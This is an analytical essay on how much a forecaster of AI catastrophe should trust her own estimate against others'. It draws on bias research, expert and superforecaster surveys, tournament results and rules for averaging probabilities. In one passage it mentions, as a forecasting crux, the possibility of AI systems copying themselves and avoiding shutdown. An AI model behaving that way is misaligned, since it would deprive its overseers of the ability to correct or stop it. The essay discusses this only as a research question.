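Intelligence and training don't seem to help people much in seeing their own biases. West and colleagues (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had a larger bias blind spot. In another study, forensic psychologists thought they were less vulnerable to bias than their colleagues, and believed that introspection was a good way to detect it. People misjudge their skill too. In Kruger and Dunning's experiments (1999), the worst performers greatly overrated themselves, while the best performers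 underrated themselves relative to others. So telling everyone to think less of their own judgment would push some people in the wrong direction, and the people who most need the advice are the least able to recognise that they need it.

Human judgment is also noisy, meaning that it varies at random. Machuca mentions software developers who, on two separate days, gave very different estimates of how long the same task would take, and fingerprint examiners who sometimes reached different conclusions about the same prints. At a major wine competition, experts who tasted the same wines twice gave the same score to only 18 percent of them. The inconsistency may be smaller than that figure suggests, since two scores can differ by a single point. Machuca also cites studies in which judges grant parole less often before a break than after it, but these are weaker evidence because, as he concedes,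 they don't compare two judgments of the same case.

Herzog (2009) tested whether people can improve an estimate by averaging it with a second, conflicting one of their own, which they can produce by assuming the first was wrong and asking why. Averaging cancels some of the noise, or random error, but not a consistent bias, because if you tend to guess too high, both of your estimates will probably be too high. Averaging two of your own estimates brings only about half the improvement of averaging one of yours with another person's. A peer's estimate is therefore useful partly because it is less likely to repeat your mistakes.

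### Can inside information break the tie?

Machuca's argument is convincing when your inside information is a feeling of clarity or fairness, because your opponent has the same feeling, and the experiments show that people have it whether or not they are biased. He also rightly points out that in a real political or religious dispute, you seldom know what evidence the other person has, how able they are, or how well they were thinking when they made up their mind. A flattering view of yourself doesn't justify ranking yourself above someone you know so little about.

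Machuca goes too far when he applies the argument to simpler cases. Suppose you see a friend sitting at your dining table, and your roommate says that nobody is there. Jennifer Lackey holds that you may keep your belief, because you know that you haven't taken drugs and that your eyesight is good. Machuca replies that your roommate can say the same, and that people who hallucinate don't know it. This is a fair reply if one of you must be hallucinating. But your roommate might be joking, as the friend might be in Christensen's example of the carefully checked calculation, and nothing in the research on bias suggests that people are often mistaken about whether they are joking. Knowing that you are sincere can therefore give you a reason to trust your own belief over your roommate's, even if feeling sober can't.

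The psychological evidence also has little bearing on information you can check. If you did the bill twice on a calculator, or kept a record of your last 50 forecasts, you aren't relying on introspection. A written record is much harder to distort than a remembered one. People who want to know how far to trust themselves would do better to record how often they are right than to rely on introspection.

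Machuca concludes that if neither side can justifiably claim to be better placed, both should suspend judgment. That follows only if nothing else bears on the question. If 95 percent of flights like Aisha's have enough fuel, her chance of having enough doesn't fall to 50 percent just because two equally doubtful calculations disagree. The bias research undermines using self-knowledge to break a tie, but people sometimes have other ways to break it.

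### Where the findings transfer poorly

Most of these experiments asked members of the public to guess unimportant facts. *Advice taking in medical decision making* notes that more recent research has tested experts on problems in their own field. These studies are closer to professional forecasting. But doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while someone forecasting a rare event decades away may never get feedback.

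The kind of question matters too. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The discounting common with distances between cities may therefore shrink or disappear when people feel unsure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a small forecasting experiment in which 69 participants gave an average weight of 0.44 to a human expert and 0.41 to a personal AI system. But a different way of estimating the weight put the AI at 0.55, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.70, so whether the estimate for the AI was above or below equal weight depended on the method.

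Experts often read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so their errors overlap. If the correlation between two people's errors is 0.5, equal averaging leaves 0.75 of the error variance and a 70/30 average leaves 0.79. Discounting a colleague's opinion therefore loses less accuracy than it would if the errors were independent, but so does not asking for it at all. Agreement among such colleagues can also mislead. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some confidence in a consensus that arises only because the opinions aren't independent. As a result, people can end up more confident in their less accurate judgments.

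A forecaster also has to decide how uncertain to be, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes revising a best guess from revising the range of probabilities around it, and examines how advice can make overconfidence worse. If one forecaster expects a technology in 2035 and another expects it in 2055, both might move to 2045 after hearing the other's estimate. Their new best guess may well be more accurate, but their disagreement gives them no reason to feel more certain and rule out 2035 and 2055.

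Forecasters can also exchange reasons, which participants in these experiments could rarely do. Keeping an estimate after finding a mistake in a colleague's model is different from ignoring a stranger's number. Researchers would therefore have to test AI risk forecasters directly to learn whether they move too little towards one another's estimates.

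## What do forecasters of AI catastrophe know about their own reliability?

People who forecast an AI catastrophe, meaning an AI-caused event that kills a large share of humanity, can't check how often they have been right, as you can with sums or weather forecasts. No such event has happened, and many of their forecasts run to the end of the century. They also disagree widely, though partly because researchers have asked them about different outcomes.

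### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median answer as 10 percent and the mean as 18.3 percent. The median had been 5 percent in 2023. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The question is also broader than catastrophe as defined above, since people could permanently lose power over their future without dying in large numbers.

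In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a narrower question. In this question, a catastrophe means AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which is over 800 million people at today's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

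Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a much lower threshold, counting either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. They consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
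|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

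The Delphi panel's figure is higher than that of LEAP's median expert, who gives a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 1 percent even if progress is rapid. The same person could consistently give both answers, because a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The paper attributes much of the difference from the researchers' answers to self-selection in the audience.

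Even within one group, forecasts can differ widely from the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the question in the 2023 survey, and that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Individual experts don't seem to allow for this much disagreement in their own forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that, across all of the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between them.

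#### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are not forecasts of catastrophe, since someone could be sure that machines will outperform people at everything by 2040 and still think that people will remain safe. But we can test how reliable forecasts of arrival are before we know the outcome, by checking whether they are consistent. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 56 years to automate. AI Impacts suggests that differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap, but says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. Whatever the reason,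 the dates researchers give depend heavily on how they are asked.

### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

The Institute has twice tested whether discussion brings people closer on AI risk. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that they asked separately about human extinction and about catastrophes killing at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. By the end, the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of about 2 percent, while the median AI expert gave it about 12 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither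 side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

For a smaller study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom staff at the project's funder and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

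The table gives each group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100. The last two columns adjust these medians using the weight of advice from the psychological experiments, with the other group's starting estimate as the advice. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and on that scale a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is nearly as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

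| Group | Before | After | Weight of advice, in percentage points | Weight of advice, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

People guessing unimportant facts move by 0.39 on average after seeing a stranger's guess. These participants had weeks to hear each other's reasons and moved much less on either scale. The discussion may not have caused even all of this small movement, since many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

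Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The groups differed over what would follow. When the organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

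The groups' failure to converge doesn't prove that either was dogmatic, because each may have had good reasons to find the other's arguments weak. But 20 percent is about 170 times 0.12 percent, so at least one group must have been very far from what the evidence supported. It was still unclear which after eight weeks of discussion.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures.

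| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

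Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to succeed 80 percent of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030.

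### Do errors about progress carry over to catastrophe?

If you think faster progress is more dangerous and then learn that you have underestimated its speed, you should usually raise your estimate of the danger. LEAP's figures give a rough idea of how much. Suppose, for simplicity, that an expert considers only slow and rapid progress, and gives catastrophe a probability of 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent, her overall probability of catastrophe rises from 4 to 8 percent.

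Doubling an estimate is a serious correction, but it would close very little of the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent. She also can't learn from the benchmark results whether 2 and 10 percent were the right figures for the two scenarios. Those figures depend on judgments about what goals AI systems will have, how hard it would be to kill people on that scale, and how governments would respond, and none of the 38 questions tested those judgments.

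The domain experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, but four surprises in the same direction are a weak basis for trusting them more about AI risk. Experts in the tournament also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there it made them more wrong. People who expect every new technology to arrive quickly would forecast AI benchmarks well and hydrogen badly, without special insight into either. Different experts answered the climate questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI experts have this tendency, only that it could explain their better forecasts.

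The Institute also checked whether participants' short-range accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This doesn't show that the estimates are equally good, because the two groups' accuracy scores were so similar that they could hardly be used to tell better judges of catastrophe from worse ones, even if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to judging catastrophe.

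Another problem with using this record is that the no-change rule did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who applied the same rule to AI catastrophe would predict every year that there would be none, and would be right until one happened.

A forecaster's track record shows how reliable they are only on similar questions, and the two sides in the 2023 discussions disagreed about which questions are similar to AI catastrophe. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened when more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread. A long record of correctly predicting slow change would therefore impress the sceptics, but the concerned group could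 reply that those predictions were about the wrong kind of question. The concerned group has no comparable record of its own, because nobody was making forecasts when humans reached those continents.

### Why the main question gives almost no feedback

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as also saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The two remarks are compatible, because you can assign a probability to something without any evidence of how reliable you are on the subject. You could usually get that evidence by waiting to see what happens, but waiting hardly helps here.

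Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe this century a probability of 0.5 percent and another gives it 10 percent. You know that one of them is right about the risk and think it equally likely to be either. Then the century ends without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 0.995 and the second 0.90, so the chance that the first was right is now

0.995 / (0.995 + 0.90) = 0.525.

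A century without a catastrophe would shift your odds from 50–50 to 52.5–47.5 in favor of the lower estimate. If each forecaster had spread the risk evenly over the years from now to 2100, the first ten years without a catastrophe would shift them only to about 50.3–49.7. You would need 30 such centuries in a row, with the same two estimates for each, to become 95 percent sure that the lower estimate was right.

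Forecasts that are further apart do a little better. The second pair of estimates below comes from the two groups at the end of the 2023 discussions. The third pair compares the median AI researcher with a typical member of the Harvard audience.

| The two estimates | Chance the lower one is right, if there is no catastrophe | Chance the lower one is right, if there is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
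| 0.5% and 10% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 55.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% and 50% | 64.3% | 16.7% |

A catastrophe would provide a lot of evidence about forecasters' reliability, as the last column shows. Survivors could score the forecasts if it killed 10 percent of humanity, but nobody could if it killed everyone. Forecasts of extinction can therefore be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, and that outcome provides less evidence about the forecasters than extinction would.

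Forecasters of other rare events can partly check their reliability by answering many questions. If you assign a probability of 10 percent to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about 100 of them should happen. If only five do, your probabilities were far too high. AI catastrophe offers only one long trial. A forecaster could show that she is well calibrated on a thousand unlikely bankruptcies and coups, but you would still have to decide whether that skill transfers to AI catastrophe.

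#### Earlier signs

People who want feedback sooner have to look for events that might show who is right about catastrophe. One of the best cruxes in the 2023 study was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions should on average narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups' median members by about 1.2 points, which would leave about 95 percent of their disagreement in place after 2030.

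Smaller disasters will probably provide evidence too. LEAP's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70 percent. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. The forecasters can expect to learn how well they judge disasters of this size. But they could be right about these and wrong about a catastrophe at least 16 million times as deadly, especially since some expect smaller disasters to prompt measures that prevent larger ones.

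Another substitute for feedback is to ask forecasters what other experts will think. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Organisers can collect such answers within weeks, but the answers measure how well forecasters know their colleagues, who may be waiting to see what the forecasters think. Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after a reader pointed out an error involving such a question, according to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

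The two groups could at least test their methods on other subjects. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The Institute suggests investigating whether people who trust these arguments are more or less accurate forecasters. One reader of the results recommended also asking whether the concerned group reasons this way about most questions or only about AI. If it is only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to.

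### What AI forecasters add

AI systems can answer far more forecasting questions than a person can, so they can build up a track record quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives language models Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in 2025, scored 0.101. Both models are now old, and their successors may well do better.

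A model's record on test questions is useful for judging its forecasts on similar questions. It can't show that the model is right about AI catastrophe, just as a thermometer that is accurate between freezing and boiling may still fail in a furnace. Scoring the catastrophe forecast later wouldn't help much either. If the century ends without a catastrophe, an estimate of 10 percent gets a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent even if the real risk was one in a million.

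Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers' answers in 2023 varied five times as much. Answers from models released since early March 2026 varied even less than those from older models.

Kauk argues that the models' answers are not independent judgments. The answers probably reflect the text the models learned from, including published surveys of experts, and the developers' choices about how the models should behave. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18 percent of their explanations. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence, just as agreement among a hundred students adds little if they all learned the view from one professor.

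More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Nobody has a record showing that the expensive models are better judges of this question, so their higher estimates don't establish that better judges are more worried. Kauk proposes testing whether models would still give similar estimates if developers kept published figures out of their training data. If they did, you could rule out simple copying, but you still wouldn't know whether the estimates were accurate.

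## How much weight should an AI risk forecaster give their own estimate?

A forecaster who can't score her estimates of catastrophe still has to decide what to do when other people disagree with her. Suppose she has studied the arguments for years and puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 percent, while others who know the same arguments put it at 1 percent. She could keep her estimate, adopt theirs, or settle somewhere in between.

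Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and of the overlapping rationalist community have argued about such choices for more than a decade. They call relying heavily on other people's judgment "epistemic modesty". Philosophers mostly discuss two people who know they are peers, while the debate about modesty is more often about a crowd in which it is unclear who your peers are.

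### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that on nearly any question your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and people who know more than you do, with your own conviction counting no more than one other peer's. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all the other's reasons. Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Oliver, who knows only that two equally good judges disagree about the tree, should say 0.6. Over ten thousand such disagreements, Oliver would do better by averaging their credences than by siding with either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally good judges, so Lewis thinks they should do the same.

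Unlike Oliver, Adam has seen the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his judgment of them. If Adam averages the two estimates and then raises the result because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he counts his opinion of the leaves twice.

Lewis thinks you should move even further toward the views of recognised experts, because their judgment may be to yours as an atomic clock is to a sundial. Anyone who wants to dismiss them has to answer his question, "How are you better?" Economists' ideological biases aren't enough reason to dismiss them if amateurs have the same biases and know less economics.

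It is hard to defer to experts about AI catastrophe, because people disagree about who the experts are. Lewis discusses a similar problem from the early 1940s, when explosives experts would probably have denied that vastly more powerful explosives were coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that they were. To know which group to believe, you had to see that the question was about physics, and seeing that was already a step towards answering it yourself. A person asking about AI catastrophe could consult machine-learning researchers, specialists in AI risk or superforecasters. Lewis suggests checking which group changes its mind when the two talk to each other, but this check doesn't help here, because neither group changed its views much in the 2023 discussions between concerned and sceptical forecasters.

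Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He advises choosing these people by signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as success in a demanding field, because the people who impress you personally probably share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-standard education. His approach lets you disagree with what they think now, as long as they would change their minds if they saw your evidence.

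Beckstead thinks you should test an unusual view by trying to convince such people of it, and that beating them in argument isn't enough. The world's cleverest creationist could out-argue an ordinary school student about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that others could out-argue him from the opposite side.

Beckstead thinks his approach is weakest when you might gain a lot and lose little by ignoring conventional opinion, and would find out fairly soon whether you were right. A start-up founder may be in that position, but someone forecasting catastrophe isn't. He also thinks it works less well when people won't consider arguments carefully, which may well be true of AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of AI, commented on the post that leading AI researchers were "exceedingly poorly motivated" to answer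 such questions well. By Beckstead's standard, other people's carelessness is a reason to trust yourself more only if you have evidence that you are more careful.

### The case against modesty

Yudkowsky set out his objections to modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). A reader on LessWrong, the rationalist forum where Lewis posted his essay as Thrasymachus, cautioned against assuming that the book was only about Lewis's strong version of modesty. Yudkowsky thinks modest people ignore information about themselves. A modest person reasons that most people who believe they have unusually good judgment are wrong, so she would probably be wrong to believe it of herself. But she may know more about herself, for example that she has practised making forecasts and checked the results.

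He compares this to dreaming. People who are asleep often believe they are awake. If you went only by how often people with that belief are right, you would have to conclude that there was about a one in three chance you were dreaming now. You can do better, because being awake has features that dreaming lacks, and you can notice them even if a dreamer wouldn't notice they were missing.

He is right that you should use everything you know about yourself. Lewis could agree, since he is requesting that kind of information when he asks "How are you better?" But the comparison with dreaming helps less when both people in a dispute are awake. Our forecaster and the sceptics may each feel that they understand the danger more clearly than the other side does.

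Yudkowsky also objects that a modest person who averaged everyone's opinions would have to believe in God, since most people do. Lewis's credence in God is about 0.1. He gives little weight to the number of believers, because they didn't reach their belief independently, and more weight to intelligent and well-informed people, who tend to be atheists. These adjustments are reasonable, but Lewis has to make them himself, so even a very modest person relies on their own judgment to decide whose opinions count.

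Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time or money they can't get back. He wanted to write a careful lesson script, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her, especially if she has heard his reasons and still disagrees. He gave her judgment more weight because he saw how one of their disagreements turned out, and forecasters of AI catastrophe lack that kind of evidence.

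The debate has most recently concerned forecasts of when AI will match human intelligence. Yudkowsky recalls meeting Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded an AI-focused hedge fund. Aschenbrenner asked why he wasn't moving his forecast towards those of all the smart people who expected it later, around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider them his epistemic peers. By his account, Aschenbrenner gave him a look of contempt and walked off.

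The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Yudkowsky. In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, Mowshowitz (2026) says defenders of modesty make the bold claim that you can't rationally favour your own view, or depart far from the experts', unless you can name specific information that they lack. He accuses them of retreating, when challenged, to the undisputed claim that other people's opinions are evidence. He argues that once you have thought hard enough about a claim, and about why someone believes it, their belief can stop being evidence.

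Suppose a hundred people think a bridge is safe because they have all read the same engineer's report, and you find an arithmetic mistake in it. If the mistake is real, it no longer matters how many people believed the report. But if a hundred competent readers missed it, you should check your own arithmetic again. Their opinions keep some weight as long as you might have misjudged their reasons, which is much more likely in a dispute about AI catastrophe than when checking a sum.

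Mowshowitz thinks events have justified Yudkowsky's low opinion of the forecasts he rejected. Many people have since moved their predicted dates far earlier, and Mowshowitz says most of the evidence that persuaded them was foreseeable. If so, Yudkowsky was right to give their original dates little weight. That doesn't show he is a better judge of whether AI will kill people. Lewis compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold bets pay off more often than chance would predict but still usually fail.

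A reader replying to Mowshowitz suggests that how modest you should be depends on the subject. You can be immodest about simple mathematics and plain observations, but less so when the evidence needs a lot of interpretation or when only a few people have seen it. AI has both problems, and the reader points out that people inside the industry have seen evidence that Yudkowsky hasn't. The same reader thinks you would need modesty even alone on a desert island, because if you believed you had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, you would probably be wrong.

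### Keeping two numbers

Our forecaster can both think for herself and listen to others by keeping two estimates. Her independent impression is what she would believe if she considered other people's reasons but gave no weight to the mere fact that they hold their opinions (Aird, 2021, *Independent impressions*). Her all-things-considered belief takes account of both.

According to *Independent impression*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, the idea seems to have begun with a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for the opinions people hold before taking one another's into account. The blogger Hal Finney then wrote a post about it. The idea attracted little attention until about 2017, when several writers used or reinvented it. One of them, Lewis, distinguishes "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

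Lewis shows what can go wrong if people announce only the estimate they reach after considering others' views. Adam's impression is 0.8, while Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average of the three is 0.53. But Beatrice averages her impression with Adam's and announces 0.6. Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. He has given Adam's impression one and a half times the weight of his own, and Beatrice's only half.

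The problem can get much worse in a crowd. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people take turns guessing the weight of a cow. Each person announces a mixture of their own observation and the average guess so far, and the more they rely on that average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer. In a calculation with a hundred people who ignore one another, the typical error of their average guess is 10 percent of one person's typical error. This rises to about 15 percent if the crowd's average makes up half of each guess, and to about 66 percent if it makes up 90 percent of each guess, in which case the last 99 people have added very little.

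Each person in the simulation might be sensible to adopt the crowd's average as their own belief. But if they announce a number that already mixes in other people's guesses, later guessers learn less about what each person saw. Lewis therefore thinks it is usually more helpful to publish the estimate a person reached before taking other people's guesses into account. When a survey asks researchers for a single probability of catastrophe, readers can't tell which of the two numbers each researcher gave.

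The forecaster can use both standpoints by keeping two numbers. From the first-person standpoint, she considers how AI systems might behave and how people might respond, and arrives at 20 percent. She can publish that figure, defend the arguments behind it, and look for the step that the sceptics think is wrong. From the third-person standpoint, she considers how often people in her position are likely to be right, and combines her figure with other people's. She should use the combined figure to make decisions.

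Choosing what to research is also a decision, so a forecaster can't neatly keep one number for research and the other for decisions. If she is wondering whether to spend ten years on AI safety, she needs the number meant for decisions. That number could still favour doing it, since a group can benefit when its members explore ideas that will probably fail. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but says that if he were made dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour. Daoust makes a related argument in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, that people with limited abilities who cooperate, as jurors do, are allowed to doubt that their own standards of reasoning are among the best available.

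Marušić and White would probably dislike the arrangement, because the forecaster treats her own conviction as one piece of information among several. But she can still explain her reasons for 20 percent and ask the sceptics for theirs, so she hasn't stopped reasoning with them. A more serious difficulty is that her impression may not be very independent. If she has spent years among worried colleagues, their opinions have influenced what she reads and which arguments seem obvious to her, and she can't easily subtract that influence. She may also forget which kind of estimate an old number was, like the person quoted in the Forum's entry who asks, "is that my impression or my belief?"

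### Combining 20 percent and 1 percent

The simplest way to combine the two estimates, 20 percent and 1 percent, is a weighted average. If the forecaster gives her own view a weight of 0.5, she gets 10.5 percent. She could instead average the log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of −1.39. A probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, or log-odds of −4.60. Their average is −2.99, which means odds of about 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.8 percent.

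With a weight of w on her own view, the log-odds of the combined estimate are

w × ln(0.20/0.80) + (1 − w) × ln(0.01/0.99).

The last column of the table shows what each weight implies about her accuracy. These implications hold if she and the others make independent errors, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and she uses the weight that gives the most accurate result.

| Weight on her own view | Plain average | Average of log-odds | Typical error of the others' estimate, compared with hers |
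|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 1.9% | Half as large |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 4.8% | The same |
| 0.7 | 14.3% | 8.7% | 1.5 times as large |
| 0.9 | 18.1% | 15.4% | 3 times as large |

The rule for combining estimates can matter as much as the weights. At equal weight, switching from a plain average to averaging log-odds has the same effect as cutting the weight on her own view from 0.5 to 0.2. Two people using the same weights could therefore get answers that differ by a factor of two.

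Lewis admits that plain averaging doesn't quite work as a general rule, but he expects a better rule to give much the same results. That holds in his own example, where averaging log-odds gives Adam and Beatrice 0.62 instead of 0.60. The results differ much more when the probabilities are small and far apart, as they are here.

The choice of rule depends on why the forecaster thinks the two sides disagree. If she thinks one side has the risk about right but can't tell which, she should use the plain average, because a 50 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 1 percent give an overall risk of 10.5 percent. If she thinks both sides are judging the same evidence, and that people are as likely to make the odds five times too high as five times too low, averaging the log-odds makes more sense.

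Each rule also has a weakness. If the sceptics said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the plain average would fall only from 10.5 to 10.0 percent. The average of log-odds would fall from 4.8 to 0.5 percent, so someone who writes "practically zero" without much thought can shift it enormously. Beckstead suspects that straight averages give cranks too much weight, and considers leaving out extreme answers, but with only two camps that would leave nothing to average. The forecaster would do better to say that equal weight gives her between 5 and 10 percent, and to admit that the range comes partly from not knowing which rule is right.

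The weight of 0.5 treats all the sceptics as one judge. On Lewis's view, if there were four sceptics, and their errors were as independent of one another's as of hers, she should count herself as one person in five, as in the first row of the table. Anyone who shared her estimate of 20 percent would count too. So she has to decide how many separate judgments there are on each side before she can choose a weight.

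### What should change the weight?

Suppose our forecaster is a specialist in AI risk, and one of the people who say 1 percent is a generalist with a good record of forecasting wars, elections and prices. Either might have good grounds for giving their own view more weight, and the same tests should apply to both.

The generalist has the better-documented record, but it covers short-range questions and provides little evidence about catastrophe. The specialist may have predicted accurately how AI systems would behave, but she needs to know more than that. It may help to split the question up. Lewis discusses astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but had no expertise in whether a rocket could produce it. Similarly, the specialist might deserve more weight on whether developers could control a powerful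 AI system, and the generalist on how governments would react to early accidents.

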